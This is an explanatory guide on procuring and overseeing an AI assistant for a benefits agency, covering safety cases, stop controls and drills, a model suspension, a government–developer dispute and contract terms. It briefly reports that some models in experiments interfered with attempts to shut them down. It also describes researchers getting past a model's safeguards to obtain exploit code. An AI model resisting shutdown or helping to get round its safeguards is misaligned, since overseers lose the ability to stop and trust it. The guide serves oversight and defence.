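While a table keeps the evidence in order, an assurance case explains why that evidence as a whole makes the assistant acceptable. It is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use, and it is usually called a safety case when the subject is safety. Nuclear operators and defence buyers used such cases long before AI developers became interested in them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

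Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the benefits agency, a short case might run as follows:

- **Claim:** The assistant doesn't increase the number of claimants who wrongly lose a payment.
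- **Argument:** Only a caseworker can suspend a payment, so wrong suspensions can rise only if the assistant leads caseworkers to make worse decisions. In a randomised trial, caseworkers with the assistant made no more wrong suspensions than those without it, within a margin the agency had set in advance.
- **Evidence:** The exported rights, the 24 refused attempts, the payment log and the results of the trial.

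The claim needs both architectural and behavioural evidence. The architectural evidence reduces what has to be tested, and the behavioural evidence covers the rest. In Lee and colleagues' example, a system without external network access cannot send data out. That conclusion is certain if the system really has no such access, whereas a conclusion from test results is only a generalisation.

Lee and colleagues' published example comes from a government procurement pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. There are no correct scores to compare it with, so they claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people, both below a threshold of 5%.

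The example shows the form of an assurance case well, but its evidence is weak for such a broad claim. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If the percentages are shares of bids, each represents about six bids in 200, so the difference between them is not evidence of a real difference. Six in 200 is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, which is above the threshold. An agency that received this case from a supplier could treat it as a reason to run a larger trial on real bids.

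The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the established term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a system. They don't accuse AI researchers of intending this, but they argue that safety cases for advanced AI risk it, because they tend to call a system safe if its developer found no problems before release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. This comparison is fair to suppliers, who choose the permissions, tools and approval steps around the model and can explain each choice, but a little unfair to developers, who can't design a model's behaviour part by part.

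One remedy is to search for defeaters, which are facts or events that would weaken or invalidate a claim. The "no reply" mark that automatically stops a payment would be a defeater for the agency's case, as would a trial that included only the most careful caseworkers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search takes a lot of work and that analysts can suffer from confirmation bias. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, therefore recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The benefits agency could ask its testers to attack the written argument as well as the software, and require an answer to each defeater before acceptance.

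The challengers need to examine the right system. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, complains that outsiders can't confirm that the model an inspector tested is the one they are using, or that the test record is complete. An agency that runs the tests itself has the complete record, but it still depends on the host to identify the model.

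An argument also becomes less certain as it depends on more parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. If the agency were only 95% sure of each part, its confidence in the whole would be 0.95^7, or about 70%. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it.

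*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) combines arguments in this way in a worked case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. One branch of the case is that the AI system lacks the ability to cause the harm, and others rely on controls and safeguards. Many of the defeaters would have defeated the inability argument on its own but weakened the whole case less, and the paper concludes that there are strong reasons to drop the inability branch. The benefits agency can likewise drop the inability argument for suspensions and rely on the payment system's refusal.

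## Who can stop the system, and how can a buyer check that they can?

The benefits agency can remove the assistant's permission to suspend payments, but it can't foresee every harm, so somebody must be able to stop the assistant if it starts producing misleading letters. Stop authority is the right and the practical means to pause, restrict or shut down a system. Different people may hold the right and the means. For example, a caseworker may have orders to stop a faulty assistant but no way to do so, while a technician at the host company could switch it off in seconds but has no way of knowing that the letters are wrong.

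### Five levels of stopping

A stop can affect anything from a single letter to the whole purchase. The table shows a typical arrangement for the benefits assistant.

| Level | Who has the right | Who has the means | What happens to work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an action | The caseworker on the case | The caseworker, if the action waits for approval | Other tasks continue |
| End a session | The caseworker or a supervisor | The same people, if the interface has a control for it; otherwise the supplier | Completed steps stand, and the rest never happen |
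| Revoke credentials | The agency's duty manager | The agency's technicians, if the agency issued the accounts | The agency's systems refuse new requests but may still process those in a queue |
| Switch off the service | The agency for its own use; supplier, host and developer under their own contracts | Supplier, host or developer | All sessions end, and unsaved work may be lost |
| Suspend the contract | The agency's contracting officer | The same officer, by written notice | The software keeps running until someone uses another level |

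Suspending the contract does not by itself stop the system. Switching off the service may not fully stop it either. If the agency only blocks its caseworkers from the supplier's website, scheduled jobs on the supplier's computers may keep changing records. Revoking the credentials that give the system access to those records is usually the step to rely on in an emergency, because the agency's technicians can do it without anyone else's help.

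Suppliers don't always document such controls. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, the survey of 30 products described earlier, Staufer and colleagues found several autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the product from use. A control may exist without appearing in public documents, so the agency should ask for a demonstration. It should also ask how narrow a stop can be, because a supervisor who has to halt the work of 200 colleagues to deal with one odd letter will probably wait.

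### Stops that depend on the model

A caseworker might try to stop the assistant by typing "stop". The model receives this as another input, and the work ends only if the model responds as the caseworker intended. A claim that it will do so is therefore a claim about the model's behaviour. The attempt can fail for ordinary reasons. The software may not pass on the message until a long series of steps has finished, or the model may take "stop" to refer only to the current letter. In experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

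The claim that revoking credentials will stop the assistant rests on the system's architecture, because the payment system refuses requests from a closed account whether the model understood the message, misread it or never received it. This works only if the technician closes every account and revokes every key the assistant uses, and the payment system checks that the account is still open. Many systems give software a temporary pass, called an access token, when it logs in, and some accept the token until it expires without checking the account again. If tokens last an hour, the assistant could keep working for up to an hour after the technician closes its account.

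A stop button may send the model a message or end the program that runs the model. To find out which, a technician can replace the model, in a test copy of the system, with a short script that sends the same request to the payment system every few seconds and ignores anything it receives. If requests still arrive after somebody presses the button, stopping the system depends on the model acting on the message.

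### A stop drill

In a stop drill, the agency introduces a fault without telling the staff on duty when to expect it, and times their response. The drill can use a copy of the system with made-up claimants. It tests the people and the procedure as well as the software.

Suppose the agency had bought the version of the assistant that can suspend payments, and a fault makes it suspend four a minute. Staff take 10 minutes to notice, 15 minutes to decide what to do and 2 minutes to revoke the credentials. The number of suspensions that go through is:

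4 × (10 + 15 + 2) = 108

Sixty of the 108 suspensions happen while people are deciding and only eight while the technician is at work, so a faster technician would hardly help. If the duty manager could order a stop without finding a director first, and the decision took two minutes, the total would fall to 56. The agency could also set an alarm to ring at the tenth suspension within five minutes, since it normally makes only about five an hour. The fault would trigger the alarm after two and a half minutes, and with both changes the total would fall to 26.

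The cap of 20 suspensions an hour suggested earlier would work even if nobody responded quickly. It would have limited the damage in the original drill to 20 suspensions, or 40 if the hourly count reset during those 27 minutes.

The clock should run until the payment log shows the last suspension. If the technician finishes after 27 minutes but the assistant's token is valid for another hour, up to 240 more suspensions could follow the first 108. A drill that ended when the technician closed the account would miss them.

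At least one drill should take place outside office hours. A fault that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and went unnoticed until 8 a.m. on Monday would last 62 hours. At four suspensions a minute, it would cause 14,880 suspensions, or 1,240 even with the cap.

One successful drill is limited evidence, because another team might have done worse, and staff are more alert just after a drill than they will be six months later. The agency should repeat the drill, particularly when staff, accounts or software change.

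### Reversal and the manual fallback

Stopping the assistant doesn't restore the 108 suspended payments. The agency first needs a list of everything the assistant changed, and the payment system's log is a better source than the assistant's own summary. If each payment takes five minutes to restore, the work will take nine hours. Some of the suspensions may have been justified, but it's usually kinder and quicker to restore all the payments first and review the suspensions afterwards, especially when the next payment run is close.

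The agency can make suspensions much easier to reverse by delaying their effect for 24 hours. Staff who discovered the fault on the same day could then cancel all 108 suspensions before anyone lost money. The agency can't recall a letter once it is in the post, so claimants who received a wrong appeal deadline would need a second letter and probably more time to appeal.

The drill should include a search for half-finished work. If a session ends after the assistant has changed a record but before it has drafted the letter, the claimant may lose a payment and never learn why.

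The agency also has to be able to work without the assistant. Suppose the assistant saves three minutes on each of 40,000 cases a month. Without it, caseworkers would need another 2,000 hours a month, or about 100 hours each working day. An agency that has cut its staff to match the saving may not have enough caseworkers to do without the assistant, even if the stop control works. It can test this by having one office work without the assistant for a day, which also shows whether newer caseworkers know how to do the job unaided.

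### Staff authority and the EU's AI Act

Staff hesitate to stop a system if they expect blame for a false alarm. For every shift, the agency should name a person and a deputy who may order a stop without asking anyone. It can require a more senior official to approve the restart, since the fault can't affect anyone while the system is off.

The EU's AI Act requires some of these arrangements for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits or to reduce or revoke those benefits. The duties don't yet apply to these systems, but they are a useful guide to what a buyer will need.

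Article 14 concerns the system's design, which is the provider's responsibility. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
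- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The fourth item matches the first level in the table, and the last is closer to ending a session or switching off the service. The reference to a safe state means the provider has to consider unfinished work. But the article sets no time limit for the stop and does not require it to work without the model's cooperation. The agency would have to add both requirements.

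Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. The deployer therefore can't wait for proof of harm. It also can't safely put off arranging a fallback, because it must suspend use even when that is inconvenient. US federal rules have related provisions, such as a duty to discontinue in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 and a right to suspend in a contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency.

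### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The supplier, the host, the developer and sometimes a government can also stop the assistant, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the agency. The cause may be an unpaid bill, a security incident, the retirement of an old model or a legal order. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to a model three days after its release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday evening, it received a US government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. It also covered Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off US citizens, but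 it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that such a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later said that, by its own assessment, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The administration signalled that the suspension might be temporary. InfoQ (2026)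 quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that the model would return to general release.

Customers could do little about the suspension except switch to another model. According to the Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, from am.ee, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from customers' own software failed. New sessions in Anthropic's products went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't affect. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, from Vietnam, reports that customers could ask for a partial refund only on subscriptions they had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. It adds that customers in the EU had more success because they could use their 14-day right to cancel.

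The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Anthropic gave no date for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, promising only to restore access as quickly as possible. If the benefits agency had depended on Fable 5 with no substitute, caseworkers would have worked without the assistant for at least 12 weekdays, which at 100 extra hours a day adds up to at least 1,200 hours.

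A substitute model would have avoided most of this work, but only if the agency had already tested the assistant with it. Otherwise the agency would have had to choose between a backlog and an untested system. The supplier might switch models automatically, so the agency should find out whether the assistant stops or changes models when its usual one is unavailable.

When the model came back, the system around it had also changed. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic's products passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A buyer of a coding assistant would have had good reason to repeat its acceptance test in July. A benefits agency's letters are less likely to set off a cybersecurity filter, but the agency could have confirmed this with little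 effort through a short run of its standard cases.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A backup model from Anthropic was enough in June because the order named only two models. But earlier in the year, a dispute over who controls how a model is used had put all Anthropic products off limits to an entire department.

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

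The Department holds that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company".

Anthropic says that it knows its models' weaknesses and that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argues that existing law doesn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

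The Department gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept its terms, and Anthropic publicly refused the day before. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier. In March the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the Department.

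Part of the litigation concerned whether Anthropic could stop or alter Claude after delivery. The Department at first argued that the company had access to the deployed model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied in a court filing that it had no visibility into the deployed system and no "kill switch", and that the Department could test models before deploying them. The government later gave up its claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department used the model. In the table's terms, Anthropic had a limited right to restrict use but not the means. It did have the means with Fable 5, because customers reached it through services that Anthropic could switch off.

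The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue there, which refers to sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It found that the Department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. According to Herbert Smith Freehills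 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. According to National Law Review, the reach is even wider, and the government could treat a software company as a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. These are ordinary features of hosted software, and the benefits assistant has both.

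As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Anthropic requested the rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November because it sees no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

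The Department's experience also shows that it can take months to stop using a system that is part of daily work. While excluding Anthropic as a risk, it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 11 September, more than six months after the order to stop, the Department was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

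## How can a buyer get this evidence from suppliers and keep it current?

The benefits agency can inspect its own payment system and time its own staff, but it depends on the supplier for much of the other evidence. Only the supplier can provide a test copy of the assistant, say which model version the assistant uses, or warn the agency before that version changes. The cheapest way to get information from a supplier is to send a questionnaire, which US state and local governments have tried on a large scale.

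### What suppliers disclose when asked

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that began in 2023, has a standard form for suppliers called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about matters such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

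The sheets were most informative about what a system was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One supplier said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 sheets gave no results, and 18 of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Suppliers that did give numbers often left out what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know what the questions were. Another reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were right.

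These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the products. A supplier that tests thoroughly may still fill in the form badly, and the 39 sheets come from a small share of the hundreds of suppliers that have used the form.

Kuehnert and colleagues blame the suppliers' incentives more than the form. The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, so suppliers treat them as advertisements. Suppliers also fear that anything they write to a public body will reach competitors through a public-records request. One supplier said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many suppliers build on another company's model and can't describe its training data.

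Kuehnert and colleagues find the sheets more useful for starting a conversation. One supplier wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. A buyer can't judge that answer, but it can ask who does the reviewing, how many outputs they see and how often they change one. An official recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to add audits, pilots and tests rather than rely on the sheets for technical evaluation.

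The benefits agency could get fuller answers by asking the sensitive questions in a confidential annex, as far as its public-records law allows. The supplier still can't provide facts it doesn't have, and the agency needs a contract to oblige the supplier to report when an answer goes out of date.

### Contract terms that produce evidence

Few AI contracts do much to help buyers get this evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. It found that 77% were standard text on matters such as indemnities, and 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights and reporting. That 5.3% is about 200 provisions, or fewer than one per contract on average. The count is only a rough guide, because one broad audit right can be worth more than ten narrow ones. But states often buy through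 one another's agreements, so a gap in the first contract can carry over to every state that uses it.

Some contracts forbid the buyer to gather evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for a generative AI platform under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school nearly accepted, even though it had experts in AI governance on its staff. It got the ban removed in last-minute negotiations, perhaps because it had more leverage than it expected, or because the clause was standard text that nobody at the company cared about. This is one anecdote about an unnamed school, but it suggests that a buyer has little to lose by asking for such a clause to be removed. A US federal agency would have had to ask, because its contracts must leave it free to test AI in high-stakes uses.

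The benefits agency's contract should explicitly give it a test copy configured like the live assistant, and the right to bring in outside testers, attack the copy and publish the results. Other agencies considering the same product could use those results. The supplier can reasonably ask to correct factual errors before publication and to repair a security flaw before anyone describes it in public, but it should not be able to veto publication. The agency also has to use these rights. Ho and colleagues mention a leading law firm that piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring what it gained.

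Logs let the agency investigate a case. For each request, the log should record the model version, the documents the assistant retrieved, the actions it attempted and the person who approved them. The agency should receive its own copy and keep it at least until the time for appeals has passed. Otherwise, if the supplier deletes logs after 30 days and a claimant appeals after 60, nobody will be able to reconstruct what happened.

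The agency learns from incident reports about faults it hasn't noticed. The contract has to define an incident, because suppliers are used to reporting security breaches, and sending 500 letters with the wrong appeal deadline isn't one. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out this gap in a contract clause on language models that the US General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed. The Coalition represents companies that sell to the US government. The benefits agency's definition could cover wrong suspensions, disclosure of a claimant's file, any action outside the assistant's permissions, and a serious fault that only the supplier would know about because another customer found it in the same version.

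Suppliers also want time to confirm an incident before they have to report it. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) propose starting the reporting deadline when a finding is confirmed rather than at the first sign of trouble. Waiting for confirmation would be too late for a fault that suspends four payments a minute. The agency could ask for a two-line warning as soon as the supplier suspects a serious fault and allow more time for the full report.

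These duties bind only the company that signs, so the contract also needs to pass them on to subcontractors and their suppliers, which is called flow-down. National Law Review advises customers to seek a right to approve the subcontractors that handle their data, and to make the vendor responsible for what those companies do. GSA's draft lets a contractor either pass on the terms or obtain a written statement that the other company has met them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replies that the large model developers offer standard terms and will neither accept passed-on terms nor provide such a statement for a single contract. Before awarding the contract, the benefits agency should therefore ask each bidder which terms its developer and host have accepted.

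A supplier can also add AI to a product after the agency has bought it. The California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* allow a court to order a contractor to stop providing unreported generative AI. A benefits agency might want the same right over an ordinary case-management system, in case the supplier adds an AI assistant in an update.

When the contract ends, the agency needs its case data, logs, test records and any instructions it has paid for, in a format that another supplier can read. GSA's draft forbids extra charges that would hinder this, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that contractors should be able to recover the cost of unusual exports. The agency can avoid this dispute by having every bidder include the price of the export in its bid. It should also specify what happens to records of a recent incident. The Association for Competitive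 Technology's *Public Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) note that GSA's draft requires contractors to delete government data at the end of a contract and also to preserve incident records for a period, without specifying which duty comes first.

Several organisations have written terms that a buyer can adapt. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists sets from the EU, Australia and others. The GovAI Coalition's terms cover performance, incident response, monitoring and auditing. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are marked as a working document, not the Commission's official position. A template can also lack the term a buyer needs most. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises a lighter set of EU clauses for having no default text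 on corrective action or audit.

The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong or wreck negotiations, so the benefits agency should decide in advance which terms it will give up. It has most reason to insist on testing, logs and change notices, because it cannot replace them with its own work.

### Setting a pass mark

The contract should state the result that the assistant must achieve to pass its acceptance test. Suppose the agency decides that wrong recommendations to suspend a payment must stay below 1% of cases, and plans to test 1,000 cases drawn at random. Ten errors may seem the obvious limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a test of n cases produces at most c errors is:

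P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The formula gives these chances of passing:

| Test and pass mark | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, at most 10 errors | 99% | 58% | 1% |
| 1,000 cases, at most 4 errors | 44% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 4,000 cases, at most 29 errors | 98% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

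With a limit of ten errors, an assistant that narrowly fails the agency's requirement would pass more often than not. A limit of four protects the agency, but more than half the time it would reject an assistant twice as good as required. Testing 4,000 cases is fairer to both sides, but it takes caseworkers about 1,333 hours instead of 333.

The contract should also limit retests, because an assistant with a 3% chance of passing each attempt has about a one in four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Before each retest, the supplier should explain what it has changed. The agency should use new files each time.

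Suppliers object to tests they can't see. GSA's draft allows the government to keep its methods for judging a model's accuracy and neutrality secret unless it uses the results to end a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology argues that contractors will charge more to cover the risk of failing an unknown test, and asks for a fixed, high-level description of the methods when the parties sign. That request is fair, and the benefits agency can meet it by disclosing the kinds of case, the scoring method and the pass mark while keeping the files secret.

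### A change schedule

The agency can't repeat every test each time the supplier changes the assistant, so it needs a schedule that matches the tests to what each change could affect.

The contract first has to say which changes the supplier must report. A list of named changes is easier to apply than a definition based on a change's effects. The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), for example, define a "substantial modification" as one that affects the system's compliance with the clauses or modifies its intended purpose. Under this definition, the supplier would have to know a change's effects before deciding whether to report it, but the tests exist to discover those effects.

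| Change | Tests to repeat before live use | Tests that can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1,000 past cases; 200 letters; attacks with hidden instructions; any stop control that relies on the model | Inventory of reach |
| Instructions | 1,000 past cases; 200 letters; a shorter round of attacks | Inventory of reach; stop drill |
| Tool | Inventory of reach; attempts at prohibited actions, including through the new tool; attacks through the tool; stop drill; past cases if the tool supplies new information | Letters, if the tool doesn't affect them |
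| Permission | Inventory of reach; attempts at prohibited actions; stop drill; attacks aimed at any added right; past cases if the assistant can read more or less than before | Letters, unless the assistant can read different files |

The 24 attempts to suspend a payment from the assistant's accounts aren't listed for the first two changes because those changes don't affect the payment system's permission check. The attempts are still quick enough to repeat after every change.

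Most repeat tests take much less work than the original ones. Two caseworkers have already decided the right recommendation for each of the 1,000 past cases, so a program can compare the new version's recommendations with theirs. People still have to read the letters, but 200 letters at three minutes each take only ten hours. The recorded answers become outdated when benefit rules change, and a supplier may learn what is in the test if the cases never change. Replacing a quarter of the cases each year would take about 83 hours.

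Using the same files for both versions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version got ten files wrong and the new one got 14 wrong, including eight that both got wrong. The old version alone was then wrong on two files, and the new version alone on six. If the versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that erred on each of the eight files where only one version was wrong, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. The agency should read the six new errors, but it doesn't yet have good evidence that the new version is worse. A split of eight to none would be stronger evidence, because it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

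The notice has to be long enough for the tests. If the attacks take two weeks, and the agency wants a week to decide and another for repairs, it needs about four weeks, which is close to the 30 days in GSA's draft clause. The supplier must also keep the old version running until the agency approves the new one. It can promise this only while the developer still offers the old model, so the agency should also ask for that model's retirement date.

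The Business Software Alliance is right that a compulsory delay on an emergency security fix would leave the government exposed to a known weakness. For urgent changes like this, the agency can accept notice afterwards, run the automated tests the same day and read the letters within the week.

Change notices will never be enough to find every problem, because ten small edits to the instructions may each look harmless but together change how the assistant treats incomplete files. The agency can run a short fixed set of cases every week, and the full schedule once a year even if nobody has reported a change. It must also apply the schedule to changes made by its own staff, who can give the assistant a new permission without telling the people who run the tests.

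### Remedies

These terms need consequences the agency would be willing to impose. Ending the contract is often too drastic a response to a late notice, so the agency could hold back a tenth of each monthly fee until the supplier delivers that month's logs and record of changes. It can also withhold a substantial part of the purchase price until the assistant passes its acceptance test, because once it has paid in full, it has to argue for a refund.

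A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will stay true, with a remedy if it isn't. Architectural claims make good warranties, because one successful attempt to suspend a payment using the assistant's account would prove a breach. A warranty on behaviour needs a number and a test, because a court could not measure "high accuracy", a phrase from one of the FactSheets. The contract can require the supplier to repair a breach at its own expense, repeat the failed tests and pay for the staff time the agency lost.

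If repairs fail, the agency may have to end the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology complains that GSA's draft sets no minimum time for a contractor to correct a fault before the government can do this. The benefits agency can allow 30 days for correction and still protect claimants, as long as it has a separate right to suspend the assistant at once. The supplier will have little reason to take a threat of termination seriously if the agency can't manage without the product. The US Department of Defense was still moving work off Claude more than six months after ordering its removal, so the agency's remedies also depend on the contract's exit terms.

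The agency may also have a claim if the supplier lied. The agency should attach the completed questionnaire and the test reports to the contract, because many contracts state that earlier sales documents don't count. If the supplier seeks payment from US federal funds, the False Claims Act may apply. A company that makes a false statement to obtain payment, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The statement has to matter to the payment, and honest mistakes don't count. The US government has already used the Act against contractors over their cybersecurity declarations.

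Heavier liability could make suppliers' answers even vaguer, since legal risk is one of the reasons Kuehnert and colleagues give for uninformative answers. A supplier can avoid making a false statement by naming a measure without giving a number. The agency can limit this by attaching liability to a short list of precise statements, such as the model version, the accounts the assistant uses and the results of named tests. For everything else, it should accept "we have not tested this" without penalty. The agency then knows what to test, which is more useful than a confident paragraph.

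### Suppliers' objections

The most serious objection is that suppliers can't report what they don't know. The Business Software Alliance says that a company building on another developer's model would have to "flow up" duties to that developer, which has no reason to accept them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement adds that such a company may learn of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes. Many suppliers are in this position, so the contract should ask only for reasonable efforts to obtain information from the developer.

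But the same association concedes that a supplier can document its own instructions, how it checks document retrieval and how it samples outputs. The supplier can also give the agency a test copy without knowing how the model works inside. Since the supplier chose the model, a buyer may prefer a bidder whose model's developer announces changes. The Business Software Alliance could help too, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as companies that build on other firms' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests that GSA negotiate terms with the developers itself and publish a list of those that accept. A national purchasing body might be able to do this, though a single benefits agency couldn't.

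Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse, because the agency's main tests examine what the assistant does and what it can access, so the supplier can keep most of its methods to itself. A supplier's instructions and methods may have taken years to refine, and a rival could copy them if they were disclosed carelessly, so the agency can sign a confidentiality agreement when it must read the instructions. The two sides are fairly close on logs. The Business Software Alliance opposes disclosing a model's internal reasoning but accepts records that let the government investigate and troubleshoot its own use.

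A broad duty to report changes is unworkable because suppliers update their products so often that a contracting officer notified of every change would soon stop reading the notices. GSA's draft counts as material any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operation. The Association for Competitive Technology replies that a modern product may change hundreds or thousands of times a day, partly through automatic adjustments to its computing resources, and that almost any of these changes could affect the system. It cites a mistyped command that caused a large outage.

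The association would have suppliers report only changes "likely" to have an effect, after weighing the importance of the component against the risk. But the supplier doesn't see the agency's work. It might judge a friendlier tone in letters to be trivial, when the change could keep a claimant from realising that a letter announces a suspension. With the agency's list of named changes, the supplier reports every edit to the instructions without having to judge its effect, and doesn't have to report changes such as extra computing capacity. The weekly cases are meant to catch mistyped commands.

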